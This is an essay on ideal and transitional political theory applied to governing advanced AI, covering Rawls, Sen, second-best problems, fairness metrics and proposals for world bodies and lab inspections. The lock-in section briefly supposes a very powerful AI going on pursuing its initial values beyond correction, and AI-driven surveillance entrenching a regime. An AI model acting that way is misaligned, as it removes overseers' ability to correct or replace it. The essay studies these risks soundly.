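# Ideal and Transitional Theory in Reasoning about the Long-Run Governance of AI

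## What ideal and transitional theory are

Ideal theory and transitional theory are two kinds of reasoning about how societies ought to govern themselves. Ideal theory is the attempt to describe a perfectly just society, or the best society that people could feasibly have. Transitional theory is the study of how to get from present arrangements to better ones. Political philosophers have argued about how the two relate since John Rawls divided the theory of justice into ideal and non-ideal parts in 1971. The argument is relevant to advanced AI because people who make long-run proposals for governing it use one or both kinds of reasoning, often without saying which.

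Two people asked who should control the most capable AI systems might give different kinds of answer. One might describe an arrangement in which a world body controls the systems, rather than any single company or country, and everyone whose life they affect has a say in running that body. The other might propose a step for this year, in which the governments of the countries where the largest developers work make those developers admit outside inspectors before each release. The first person has not explained why the United States, China or any large company would give up control, and the second has not explained where inspection leads. Inspection might lead towards the world body, or it might make private control respectable enough that nobody tries to replace it.

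In *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford, Dafoe (2018) described AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. He distinguished the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use these systems, which governance concerns, from the technical question of how to build them, which belongs to AI safety. Dafoe also defined superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at all important tasks. Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes very hard to change once it exists.

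### Rawls's two parts

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defined the task of ideal theory as finding the principles that would regulate a perfectly just, or "well-ordered", society. Its members share a public understanding of what justice requires, its main institutions follow that understanding, and nearly everybody accepts and follows the principles, a condition known as full compliance. Rawls also assumed favourable circumstances, meaning that the society's wealth, technology and culture make just institutions possible.

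Assuming full compliance sets aside many of the problems AI policy deals with. Suppose a principle caps how much computing power anyone may use to train a single AI system. If every developer keeps to the cap, nobody needs inspectors, penalties or a way of catching secret projects, and the remaining questions are whether the cap is fair and whether it serves a good purpose. On one common reading, Rawls assumes full compliance so that we can first judge a principle by what happens when people follow it, and deal with those who break it afterwards.

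Rawls's ideal theory still takes account of human nature. He assumed, for instance, that people respond to material incentives, and he rejected principles that could not stay stable among people as they are. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he turned to relations between whole societies, he called the result a "realistic utopia", meaning the best principles that general facts about human life allow. Brown (2002), in *The construction of a 'realistic utopia'*, explains how that book divides ideal from non-ideal theory. Ideal theory covers liberal peoples and also "decent" ones, which meet minimum standards of human rights and do not attack their neighbours. Non-ideal theory covers societies that are not well-ordered, including outlaw states. Applied to AI, ideal theory covers an agreement among states that keep their word, while non-ideal theory covers what to do about a state that trains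 a banned system in secret.

*The Law of Peoples* also contains the description of non-ideal theory that later writers quote most. There, non-ideal theory is the study of how people might reach the long-term goal, or work towards it, usually in gradual steps. The steps should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. For the inspection rule, that means asking whether a government may force its way into a private laboratory, whether a legislature would pass the law, and whether the inspectors would find anything.

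Rawls thought theorists could work out the non-ideal part only after choosing an ideal. He called the ideal part the only basis for a "systematic grasp" of the more pressing problems of injustice.

### A definition that leaves the order open

Defining non-ideal theory as the search for steps towards the long-term goal is a little too convenient, because someone must then supply the goal first, which gives ideal theory priority by definition. The definition rules out, without argument, the view that people can find an injustice, work out its causes and repair it without a picture of a perfect society.

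Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, gets round this with a "minimal conception", which defines ideal theory only as theorising that aims to characterise ideal or perfect justice. A theorist may add full compliance, favourable circumstances or a focus on abstract principles if they help with the task at hand, but none of them is part of the definition. He then defines non-ideal theory by the questions that people face in an unjust society: what makes one society more just than another, which goals to adopt, and which responses to injustice are appropriate or permissible. These definitions leave open whether people need an account of the ideal to answer those questions well, so that has to be argued separately.

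(Barrett is by his own account a critic of ideal theory. He thinks it sometimes helps and deserves no special place. One can take over his definition without taking over his verdict.)

The definition deliberately leaves vague whether "perfect" means the best that is feasible or the best that anyone could conceive. The two soon differ in the case of AI, because nobody in the best conceivable world would want to misuse a superintelligence, while somebody in the best feasible world probably would, and a just society would need institutions to stop them.

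With the definitions in place, Barrett separates three uses that a theorist might make of an ideal. Rawls had run them together.

| Use of the ideal | What it is for | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Ranking societies as more or less just | Preferring control by an elected government to control by one company, because it comes closer to an ideal in which everyone affected has an equal say |
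| Target | Setting a long-term goal for reform | Aiming at a world body that controls the most capable systems, and backing inspection rules now because they lead towards it |
| Gauge | Judging which responses to injustice are permissible | Deciding whether an engineer may leak safety results that her employer has hidden, by asking what secrecy a just society would let the employer keep |

People often want one ideal to serve more than one of these purposes. Wiens (2014), for example, describes the view that ideals give us targets to approach by incremental steps and also help settle the criteria for judging reforms along the way. But an assumption that is harmless in one use can be absurd in another. Rawls simplified his first book by imagining a society with no contact with any other. That may be a fair assumption if you only want to measure the justice of a country's domestic institutions,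 but hardly anyone would want to bring about such isolation. Similarly, it is reasonable to assume that every developer obeys the safety rules when describing a perfect industry to compare with real ones. Full compliance is a dubious policy goal, though, since a regime that can survive some cheating is probably better than one that works only if there is none.

So a person can accept one use of an ideal and reject the others. Someone might rank futures by their distance from an ideal but think it reckless to aim for that ideal. Someone else might think the ranking hopeless (there are serious objections to measuring justice by distance from perfection) but still consult an ideal of fair dealing before deciding what they may do to a rival.

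### Whether to keep the labels

Simmons (2010), in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, complained that Rawls's terminology had become commonplace but few people had examined the distinction carefully. Many have examined it since, and they have produced more definitions. McPherson and Plunkett (2023), in *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of "Ideal Theory" and "Non-Ideal Theory"*, propose that political philosophers give up both terms.

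In an influential classification, Laura Valentini found at least three ways people distinguish ideal from non-ideal theory. Depending on the meaning, ideal theory is the kind that assumes full compliance, ignores feasibility, or describes an end state rather than the transition to it. McPherson and Plunkett point out that these three meanings don't cover everyone's usage. Zofia Stemplowska counts a theory as non-ideal if its recommendations are desirable and achievable from our current situation. For Elizabeth Anderson, the difference is whether theorists treat their ideals as hypotheses and test them against experience.

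They doubt that a single good meaning can be found among these uses, because idealising assumptions vary so much. A theorist can idealise people's obedience, knowledge, motives or history, and can do so slightly, by assuming that citizens understand their own constitution, or extravagantly, by assuming that they are omniscient. The reasons for idealising also vary. Perfect obedience might be part of what "perfectly just" means, or assuming it might just keep a problem small enough to think about. The risks vary too, from irrelevance to assuming away the injustice that most needs attention.

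They argue that a technical term is useful if it marks a real division in the subject or adds precision, and that "ideal theory" does neither. The term also invites bad inferences. For example, a writer might assume that all developers comply with a training cap, which is reasonable when asking whether the cap is fair, but then keep that assumption when discussing whether the cap would prevent a catastrophe. Calling both discussions "ideal theory" makes the mistake easy to miss. Another writer might assume perfect cooperation between governments while insisting that companies will only ever follow profit. There may be a good reason to be so much more optimistic about governments than about companies, but calling the argument "ideal theory" doesn't provide one.

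They also don't think that redefining the terms would rescue them. Returning to Rawls's exact usage would require a whole field to change its habits for no clear gain. A broader reform would define an ideal theory of something as a theory of that thing in its perfect form. This is very close to Barrett's minimal definition, so their two objections to it matter here. First, two theorists who build different assumptions into "perfect justice" may not actually disagree, since each may be right relative to their own assumptions. Second, the reform leaves "non-ideal" undefined. Barrett's list of questions answers the second objection fairly well. The first still stands, and it is more pressing because he chose to leave "perfect" ambiguous between the feasible and the conceivable.

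McPherson and Plunkett still think some of the work called ideal theory is worth doing, and they regard dismissing all of it as another bad inference that the label encourages. They advise saying which assumption you are making, how far you are taking it and why.

This is good advice, and a writer can follow it without dropping the words. They are worth keeping mostly because they are familiar. Rawls's critics and defenders both use them, and Dafoe's agenda for AI governance has a section on "ideal governance", a closely related term. McPherson and Plunkett grant that familiarity is a benefit but consider it a small one, and they are probably right. This report keeps the labels but always specifies whether "ideal" means a benchmark, a target or a gauge. It uses "end state" for the destination and "transitional" for the route.

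### How the distinction entered AI governance

Dafoe's agenda split the field into three clusters. The technical landscape covers what AI could do, how soon, and how safely. AI politics covers the conflicting interests of firms, governments, publics and researchers, and how they might cooperate. AI ideal governance covers what those parties would build if they could cooperate well enough. He compared the field to building a city, which needs people who know the price and strength of steel, people who understand what the developers, residents and businesses are fighting over, and people who draw up master plans for the best city. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out the subject of transitional theory, the period when people have to live in the half-built city.

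Researchers in this programme have considered both what to aim for and how to get there since it began. In *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, Kumar (2016) listed the ongoing projects of Bostrom's research centre, including a paper by Bostrom and Dafoe on what to want from AI outcomes and potential paths to getting it.

Dafoe's "ideal" differs somewhat from Rawls's. The supposition of sufficient cooperation resembles full compliance, but Dafoe also wanted proposals that powerful parties would have an incentive to accept, and visions that would be politically stable. This is closer to a realistic utopia in which parties still bargain. His reasons for the work also differ. He argued that a clear account of what we are trying to achieve helps us to steer, which is the target use, and that an appealing shared vision makes cooperation easier now, because powerful actors will agree to more if they can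 see a long-term plan compatible with their interests. The second purpose does not fit neatly into the table above, because a vision could calm a race between two countries even if neither ever achieved it.

What about the route? In the 2018 agenda it appears as what is left over once someone has found an attractive enough model. The problem then reduces, Dafoe wrote, to a question of sequence, namely how to get from the world as it is to the model that everyone finds attractive. "Reduces" is optimistic. Elsewhere in the same document, under politics, he set out four models for an international institution that might help states avoid an AI arms race:

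- an agency that sets safety standards
- an agency that also checks compliance, rules on breaches and authorises states to impose sanctions
- an agency strong enough to enforce cooperation itself
- an agency that controls the dangerous technology and has a monopoly on it

He judged the first almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible. For the others, especially the last, he asked what could persuade great powers to give up so much. You can read the list as alternative end states or as successive stages. Dafoe observed that international cooperation often starts with norms, moves on to weak treaties and ends in institutions, which suggests the second reading. Whether an agency that only sets standards would grow into one with a monopoly is a question about politics and history that a better description of the final stage will not answer.

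In a set of slides, Dafoe (2019) added policy alongside the original three clusters and described it as translating long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. The wording implies, as Rawls's did, that the goals come first. Dafoe had said in 2018 that the cluster meant to supply those goals was the least developed part of both his agenda and the field.

### Why speed and lock-in raise the stakes

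In most areas of politics, confusing end states with next steps does limited damage because reformers can try something, see what it does, and change course. Two features of advanced AI could take away that ability to correct mistakes.

One is speed. Dafoe asked his readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push of 6 to 24 months would give it superhuman capabilities in strategic domains, which might include persuasion, cyber-operations, engineering and AI research itself. Governments might then get to take one or two significant steps before the balance of power changed. They would have little time to work out a theory of the just society, or to find out by trial and error that their first step was a mistake. *Governing the AI Revolution*, CISAC's notice of a talk by Dafoe at Stanford, describes the deadline for solutions as unknown but possibly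 close.

The other is lock-in. Institutions are hard to change even without AI. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, give the example of the US Constitution, which still constrains what Americans can decide today, and note that many former colonies still struggle to get rid of institutions their colonisers left behind. They then describe how AI might make institutions far harder to change. A totalitarian government with AI-driven surveillance could hold on to power for a very long time, or a very powerful general AI could go on pursuing whatever values it had at the start. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but they suggest that a step in a transition could be very hard to reverse.

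Governments alarmed by a near-disaster might put all large AI projects under one agency for five years. That may be defensible as a temporary measure. Dafoe acknowledged that safety might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with the power to shut them down, but he also put robust totalitarianism first in his list of catastrophic risks. If the agency can use the systems it controls to make itself impossible to remove, the five-year measure is in effect the end state, even though nobody judged whether it would be acceptable as one.

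The risk of lock-in is a reason to think about end states sooner but also to be slower to commit to one. It gives some support to settling on the ideal before taking steps, since the last chance to choose an arrangement is a bad time to start thinking about which one is best. Dafoe adds that it may be easier to agree on sharing future wealth today, while nobody knows who will own it, than once somebody owns it. But lock-in also makes being wrong about the ideal much more harmful, and people have often been wrong about ideals. Given our poor record of prediction, Schmidt and Barrett suggest that reformers might do better to build institutions that are good at improving themselves than to work towards a blueprint.

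### Five decisions

Anyone who proposes a world body to control the most capable AI systems, or judges such a proposal, has to make five decisions.

1. How to compare futures. Is a world with the body better than one with several well-inspected companies, and does saying so require a picture of the best world?
2. What to aim at. The body itself could be the goal, or the goal could be something short of an end state, such as a position from which people can still choose well later.
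3. How to test the route. Somebody has to check that each step is possible, that the means are permissible, and that the losses along the way are worth bearing.
4. Whom to count on. The proposal needs people, groups or institutions with both the power and a reason to get it adopted, and the most powerful ones may be those with the most to lose from it.
5. Whether the proposal has to name the body that would carry it out, or whether it can be worth making while nobody yet exists who could.

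## Whether comparing AI futures requires a picture of the best one

Take two possible futures. In one, a world body controls the most capable AI systems. In the other, several companies control them, and public inspectors check each system before its release. Suppose somebody claims that the world with the single body is more just. What would make the claim true? One answer is that this world lies closer to the ideal. In general form:

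> Society x is more just than society y if and only if x deviates less than y from ideal justice.

Barrett (2022), in *Deviating from the ideal*, calls the view that comparing options requires a picture of the best one the benchmark view. Elsewhere he compares it to a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest. A judge who has never seen Chaplin doesn't know how to rank the contestants, and even one who has can't explain her ranking without mentioning him. If justice works like the contest, anyone comparing AI futures should start with a picture of the best one.

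### Knowing, explaining and working out

The benchmark view could give the ideal priority in three ways:

- **Epistemic:** nobody can know which of two societies is more just without knowing what the ideal is.
- **Explanatory:** people may know which society is more just without the ideal, but what makes it more just is its smaller distance from the ideal.
- **Methodological:** the best way to settle hard comparisons is to work out the ideal first.

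The epistemic version is false. People who disagree completely about the perfect society agree that abolishing slavery made societies more just. Nor does anyone need a theory of perfect AI governance to see that a company makes things worse if it uses its models to rig an election. Critics bring up slavery against Rawls, but he never held the epistemic version. He thought we should revise our judgements about particular cases and about the ideal in light of each other until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. He treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any acceptable ideal had to respect.

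The explanatory version is harder to dismiss, and it supports the methodological one. Easy cases like slavery need no theory. Choosing between the world body and the inspected companies is a hard case, so we want a criterion, and if the correct criterion mentions the ideal then we need the ideal to apply it. (You could resist this step by denying that people make moral progress through general criteria at all, but that is a dispute about ethics in general.)

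### Sen's mountains

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that comparisons of justice don't need an ideal, just as you can find out that Mont Blanc is higher than Ben Nevis without having heard of Everest. Kamm reports in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen made the same point about paintings, saying that nobody needs to know what the perfect picture would be to judge a particular Picasso worse than a particular Van Gogh.

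Kamm also describes Sen's defence of incomplete rankings, which holds that we can answer some questions about comparative justice without being able to answer them all. This helps when comparing AI futures. Someone might be certain that the world body and the inspected companies are both better than a single company that answers to nobody. They would then know enough to oppose the single company, even if they had no idea which of the other two is better.

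The mountain example shows only that some comparisons can be made without an ideal, and leaves open whether comparisons of justice are among them. Mountains can also be ranked by how near they are to the summit of Everest, and that ranking does refer to the highest one. Even Barrett, who rejects the benchmark view, thinks that the earlier criticisms of it fail. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, also rejects Sen's claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant. It keeps his practical advice that theorists should spend less effort on perfect justice and more on changes that would make things more just. That advice doesn't depend on the redundancy claim, since theorists can devote too much effort to something useful.

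### When likeness to the ideal misleads

A more damaging objection comes from economics. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when a market can't satisfy one of the conditions for perfect efficiency, satisfying more of the others may not make it more efficient, and may make it less so. A textbook example is a monopolist whose factory pollutes. The ideal market has both competition and a price on pollution. If nobody can put a price on the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may do harm, because the monopolist was limiting output to keep prices high and so was polluting less than competitors would.

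Suppose that in the ideal AI future, anybody can download and adapt the most powerful models, and everybody uses them safely. Open access is attractive because no company can then decide who gets the benefits of AI. But if some people use the models to attack hospitals or make weapons, opening them to more people may no longer be an improvement.

A toy calculation shows how it could fail to be. Let *o* be the share of people who have access and *s* the share of use that is safe. Say that access for everyone brings benefits worth 10 units, and that it would bring harm worth 100 units if all the use were unsafe. Then the value of a world is

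V = 10*o* − 100*o*(1 − *s*).

When all use is safe, V = 10*o*, so wider access is always better. If *s* is fixed at 0.8, V = −10*o*, so wider access is always worse.

| World | Access (*o*) | Safe use (*s*) | Total shortfall from the ideal | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Open access, some unsafe use | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −10 |
| Restricted access, some unsafe use | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −2 |

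The open world is much more like the ideal than the restricted world is, but it is the worse of the two. The numbers are invented, and others would favor openness. If *s* = 0.95, for example, then V = 5*o*, and wider access helps again. A better model would also include the power that restricted access gives to whoever controls it. The example is therefore not an argument against open models, but it does show that someone has to find out how much harm unsafe users would do, which can't be learned from studying the ideal.

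Safeguards raise the same problem. An ideal society with full compliance has no AI inspectors and no fund to compensate people harmed by AI systems. Abolishing both would make our society more like the ideal one, but that is no reason to abolish them.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2020) extends the theorem to the choice of principles, so comparing societies by abstract principles instead of concrete institutions isn't safe either. For example, transparency about a model's flaws is good where readers will repair them, but it may be bad where attackers will exploit them first.

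### Revising the ideal or the measure

Defenders of the benchmark view can reply that these examples describe the ideal wrongly. They can say that an ideal society may still contain wrongdoing but handles it well, as a body with a good immune system handles infection. Inspectors are part of that society, so abolishing them takes us further from it. This reply explains why inspectors should stay, but a world in which nobody tries to misuse AI still seems more just than one in which inspectors catch everyone who tries. A benchmark, unlike a goal, doesn't have to be achievable, so it is hard to see why it should be less than perfect.

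The more general reply is that the examples use the wrong measure of distance. Counting the features that two societies share is crude. We should measure whatever makes the ideal society ideal, such as how little oppression it contains. A society with inspectors is then closer to the ideal than the same society without them, because it has less oppression. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz spelled out the assumptions behind this reply in 2022. If we describe states of the world by their intrinsically valuable features, and more of each feature is always better, then the best achievable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. Access to AI models probably isn't valuable in itself. If we describe the worlds in the table by their people's freedom, health and safety instead, the puzzle goes away.

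So, unfortunately, does the need for an ideal. Let V(x) be how well society x does on everything that matters, and V\* the ideal's score. The distance of x from the ideal is V\* − V(x). Then x is closer than y exactly when

V\* − V(x) < V\* − V(y), which is the same as V(x) > V(y).

The ideal's score cancels. Anyone who can work out the two distances could already rank the societies. If x has less oppression than y, that explains both why x is more just and why it is closer to a society with no oppression. This is the redundancy objection that Barrett developed, and together with the second-best problem it makes a dilemma:

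1. To rank societies by distance from an ideal, we need an ideal and a way to measure distance from it.
2. We can measure surface likeness, such as shared institutions, or we can measure what fundamentally matters.
3. If we measure surface likeness, we run into second-best problems and get some rankings wrong.
4. If we measure what fundamentally matters, we can rank the societies by that measure directly, and the ideal is redundant.
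5. Either way, the ideal doesn't explain which society is more just.

(The ideal may be redundant even earlier. How did we decide which society was ideal? If we compared candidates by how free and equal their members were, we already had the values we needed to compare any other two societies.)

The ideal cancels out of comparisons because more of what is good, or less of what is bad, is always better. The one exception would be a fundamental quantity with a best amount somewhere in the middle, since we would have to know that amount to rank anything. Barrett says he has never met a plausible principle of justice like this, and it would be odd to hold that five units of oppression are better than four. The number of developers of the most capable AI systems is not such a quantity, even though one is too few, because nobody can check it, and a thousand may be too many, because nobody can stop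 all the misuse. A middling number is best only because it keeps both domination and misuse low, and less of either is always better, so the number does not matter in itself once we have measured those two. Someone may still find a better candidate, but Barrett seems right to present the dilemma as a burden that defenders of ideal theory have yet to meet.

### What the ideal is still good for

Defenders can give up priority and claim only that ideals are relevant, which is difficult to disagree with. In reflective equilibrium, every confident judgement constrains the others. Suppose someone ranks AI futures purely by total welfare and finds that the top one has a superintelligence looking after billions of contented people who have no say in anything. If she is sure that this isn't the best possible world, then her criterion is missing something, though she may instead decide that her conviction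 was wrong. Either way, she has learned something by thinking about the ideal.

Imagining a surveillance state that nobody can remove can teach us what to value in a future, just as imagining an ideal society can. Barrett argues that dystopias, history and science fiction constrain our criteria as ideals do, so the ideal is one benchmark among many. The ideal can also be a poor guide to the comparisons people face. Two people may agree that the best world has neither misuse nor domination, and still disagree about how much misuse to accept to avoid a monopoly. Their agreement about the best world doesn't settle that question, which is much closer to the real choice.

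### Fairness as distance from parity

The benchmark view already has practical consequences in machine learning. Companies and public agencies use predictive models to help decide whom to hire or release on parole, and many researchers have worked on technical methods for making these decisions fair. According to Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, researchers usually start with an ideal, such as that a person's sex should make no difference to getting a job. They turn it into a fairness metric, a formula for how far apart two groups are. One such metric is demographic parity, which holds when the algorithm selects the same share of each group. Then they make the algorithm as useful as possible while keeping the gap small. Fazelpour and Lipton call this ideal theory on a small scale because it aims to minimise distance from the ideal.

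They argue that fairness metrics hide the causes of gaps between groups. In American higher education, the gap between white and East Asian students appears to favour the Asian students despite a history of discrimination against them, while discrimination produced the gap between white and Black students. Both gaps violate demographic parity, and the metric doesn't distinguish between them. Fairness metrics also miss wrongs that involve no comparison. A judge who refuses parole to every defendant without looking at the cases achieves perfect parity but wrongs them all. Nor does a gap settle who should act. If schools discriminate and employers then hire on the basis of education, the gap doesn't determine what the employers owe the applicants.

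Their best evidence is an experiment that Lipton ran with two colleagues in 2018 on real admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithms had to ignore gender and still admit men and women at equal rates, so they used proxies such as the applicant's subfield. This favoured people in subfields that more women had historically chosen, like human-computer interaction, and penalised people in male-dominated ones like machine learning, including the women. The overall gap closed, but women in the subfields with the smallest share of women were worse off. This is a small-scale second-best problem, because imposing both gender-blind admissions and equal rates on an unequal world did harm, even though a perfectly fair world might well have both.

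Other researchers have proved that several popular fairness metrics generally can't all hold at once. Fazelpour and Lipton take this to show that one decision-maker, who controls only her own predictions, can't bring an unjust world up to the ideal in every respect at the same time, rather than that fairness is impossible, as people sometimes conclude. Closing one gap may widen another, so she needs a reason to care more about one of them, and she can't get that reason from the ideal alone.

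A defender of ideals could fairly reply that the fault lies in choosing parity, a crude measure, but anyone who supplies a better one faces Barrett's dilemma again. Fazelpour and Lipton would keep ideals, which they treat as hypotheses, as Anderson does, and they think the metrics are useful as warnings. They object to taking a small gap as proof of fairness, as the hiring company Pymetrics did when it relied on demographic parity alone to call its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

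Hiring software is very different from the government of superintelligence, but the same mistake would be easy to make there. If an index scored AI futures by how many countries had a seat on a world governing body, a future in which every country had a seat but one company wrote all the rules would get the highest possible score.

### The charge of ideology

The objections so far have been that ideals are misleading or unnecessary for ranking societies. The philosopher Charles Mills made a more hostile one in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). He wrote that ideal theory relies on "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual", and that it leaves out domination and exploitation. He concluded that only the privileged could benefit when philosophers ignore the subordination of women or centuries of white supremacy. He thought ideal theory suits them because their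 lives come closest to the ideal, so they notice least how reality differs from it.

Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, applied the charge to a field he thought was thriving academically but hardly changing the industry it studied. He wanted to explain this without accusing his colleagues of bad faith. Part of his explanation is that AI ethics draws people from many disciplines, so nearly everybody is a novice at something. Two scholars from different backgrounds can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and build a model of it together, but deciding what fairness means in a range of real cases is much harder. The other part is that the technology industry supports much of the field, and abstract ideals let researchers avoid awkward questions about labour conditions and profits. Estrada was reporting what he had seen as a member of the field, and he didn't test whether researchers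 with less industry funding idealise less. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could easily apply to long-run governance, where an oil state, an AI company and a human rights group could all sign a sentence about "benefit for all humanity".

The research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch makes a related complaint about long-term thinking on AI in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025). It objects to treating artificial general intelligence as inevitable, because that turns something people could choose or avoid into a fixed constraint on every other choice. It also objects to false precision. If you multiply even a 1% chance of affecting humanity's survival by a nearly unlimited number of future people, the product outweighs any harm to people alive now. Finally, it argues that a focus on extinction only looks neutral. Everybody agrees that extinction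 is bad, so concentrating on it lets people avoid questions they disagree about, such as who should own AI systems and whose rights count.

Loi and colleagues have a slightly different target from Mills's, since the picture they think distorts our reasoning is mostly one of catastrophe. The danger for someone ranking futures is similar, because one enormous quantity at the end of the scale can make every other difference between two worlds seem negligible. Some of their arguments are weaker. They say that expected utility theory ideally uses observed frequencies rather than personal judgements, but decision theorists have had a version for personal probabilities since the 1950s. They also say that worries about superintelligence cost companies nothing in the near term. That is true of worries that lead only to more research, but a cap on training or a delayed release costs a developer money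 at once, and people defend both on long-term grounds. Loi and colleagues do accept that future people matter and that long-term risks are serious. They ask that human rights and democratic institutions stay in the comparison, partly because eroding them could leave a society unable to deal with a catastrophe.

Defenders of ideal theory have made the charge of ideology against their critics in turn. They argue that demanding practical relevance from all theory may itself reflect managers' preference for quick, measurable results. It may also confine people to small improvements and stop them noticing that the whole arrangement is unjust. A foundation that pays only for proposals a legislature could pass this year will get many papers on inspection rules and none on whether private companies should own AI systems. Barrett observes that each charge assumes the theory it attacks dominates the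 field, so both would lose most of their force if some people did each kind of work. Neither charge shows that any particular ranking is wrong, but both give us a reason to check where a list of values came from, because people who draw one up while imagining a perfect world may leave out what matters most to those the present world treats worst.

### How to rank two futures

If this is right, the way to compare AI futures is to write down what matters, including what people who live under AI systems already complain about, and rank the options on each item. Here is how one person might rank three futures:

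| What matters | World body | Several inspected companies | One company, no inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few disasters and little misuse | Best | Middle | Worst |
| A say for the people affected | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Being able to remove whoever is in control | Middle | Best | Worst |

These entries are guesses about how each arrangement would work, and better evidence might change them. If they are right, the uninspected company does worst on every item, and we can reject it without deciding how much each item matters. The choice between the other two depends on how much it matters that whoever is in control can be removed. Somebody who started from the ideal could easily miss that item, since in a perfectly just world nobody in control would need removing.

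The ideal serves as a consistency check at the end, when we ask which conceivable world would score highest on the list. With this list, it could be a world that prevents all misuse by watching everyone all the time. If that is plainly not the best world, the list is missing privacy, and we should add it and rank the three options again. The bottom of the scale is worth checking in the same way.

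One can usually tell when someone has relied on the ideal for more than this. They may recommend a change because a perfect society would have it, but be unable to say what the change would do in ours. They may want to drop a safeguard because good people wouldn't need it. Or they may read about a loftier ideal, learn nothing new about either of the futures they are comparing, and change their minds about which is better.

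## Deciding whether to aim at an ideal end state

Someone who can rank AI futures without a picture of the best one may still want that picture when deciding what to work towards. Simmons argues this in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* by comparing the pursuit of justice to climbing in a mountain range, where height stands for justice. A climber who wants to get as high as possible and always walks uphill may end up on a foothill, separated from the highest peak by a valley. She can compare heights without knowing about that peak, as in Sen's example, but she needs to know where it is to choose her route.

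Control of AI by several well-inspected companies might be a foothill of this kind. Each improvement in the inspections makes the world a bit more just, but it may not bring control by a world body any closer and may even make it unattainable.

A target is useful only in cases like this, where a gain now makes the ideal harder to reach. If every improvement also led towards the ideal, people could reach it by fixing whatever problems they faced, without knowing what it was. Defenders of targets say that people should sometimes, but not always, give up a gain today for the sake of the end state, and that they can't do this sensibly without knowing what the end state is.

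### How good reforms get in each other's way

Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, accepts that such conflicts occur and traces them to two dynamics. The first, which he calls combinatorial complexity, is that two reforms can each be an improvement alone but do harm together. This is the second-best problem as it arises for reformers. Suppose a government lets AI developers agree among themselves to delay a risky release, which competition law might otherwise forbid. That could well be an improvement while there are many developers and new ones can enter the market. Licensing only three developers, so that inspectors can keep up with them, could also be an improvement as long as the three compete. But if the government does both, the three companies face no new competitors and have permission to coordinate, which they could use to fix prices as easily as to delay dangerous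 systems.

The second dynamic, transitional complexity, arises when the order of reforms matters. Two reforms would be good together, but making one first blocks the other. In the example, the three licence holders earn large profits, so when a later government proposes to hand the most capable systems to a world body, they have the money and motive to stop it. Barrett describes this as lock-in through interest groups. He also warns of backlash, where a reform sets off a campaign to reverse it, as the prohibition of alcohol did. A treaty that founded the world body before the public saw any need for it might collapse and discredit the idea for a generation.

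Reforms interact, so a planner has to think about the whole arrangement. Early reforms also constrain later ones, so she has to think far ahead. Both facts seem to be reasons to aim at an ideal end state, which is the most comprehensive and most distant goal she could have.

Barrett counts a step as progress towards such a goal if it raises the chance of ever reaching it or shortens the time needed to get there. These criteria can conflict, since a revolutionary path may be quick if it works but unlikely to work. Under this definition, a step can be progress even if it makes society less like the goal. For example, national inspectors might teach governments how to supervise AI, and so prepare the way for a world body that would not need national inspectors.

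### The case for describing ideals for AI

In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, Karnofsky (2022) asked what system of governance somebody should set up if they could start from scratch. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked because the heads of several organisations had told him that no ordinary corporate structure suited them. A company whose AI might change the world forever shouldn't answer only to its shareholders. But a nonprofit board may answer to hardly anybody, founders who keep a controlling stake are close to dictators, and a small start-up can't hold worldwide elections.

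What he often saw instead was people putting together something close to the usual structure and hoping to sort it out later. Karnofsky thought this was the right choice given how little research they had to draw on, but it made him nervous, because a structure gets harder to redesign as more people acquire a stake in it. He called choosing a system of governance a "one-time thing" in an important sense, since any later change has to go through the rules already in force. He wanted a field of experts who could tell founders about less common designs, such as these:

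- choosing decision-makers by lot and paying them to spend months on the question
- letting a coalition with 20% of the votes control 20% of the budget, where today a bare majority controls all of it
- holding a vote every so many years on a completely new constitution, with the ten most popular drafts on the ballot

In the same year, Rory Gillis defended research on what Dafoe had called AI ideal governance against the charges that it is dangerous, demotivating and no help in deciding what to do. One alleged danger is that a blueprint for everybody leaves no room for different kinds of life. Gillis answered that a blueprint can describe institutions and leave people's private lives alone, and he cited a poll by Karnofsky in which a utopia built on individual freedom did much better than less liberal ones. The other alleged danger is that an enticing vision may tempt people to drop ordinary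 safeguards. Gillis replied that people can revise a utopia when they think of something better. To the charge that ideals demotivate, he replied that some people respond more to hope than to warnings of extinction.

Gillis answered the last charge by arguing that the choice of end state changes what people should do now. Suppose AI could take over either only the dull jobs or all jobs. Someone who prefers the first future has a reason to develop AI systems that work alongside people, while someone who prefers the second has a reason to prepare a universal basic income. Gillis admitted that nobody knows how AI will develop, and suggested choosing broad aims that people could reach by several routes.

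A reader objected in the comments that almost any detailed theory of this kind would be too strange to be useful. Even on cautious assumptions, advanced AI could end most employment, lengthen lives, make it possible to watch everyone and greatly increase wealth. An educated medieval European would be baffled by our society, where rulers claim no divine right and the economy depends on lending at interest, and we should expect to be just as baffled by a society transformed by advanced AI. Since AI governance already struggled to be taken seriously, the reader feared that strange proposals would discredit the field.

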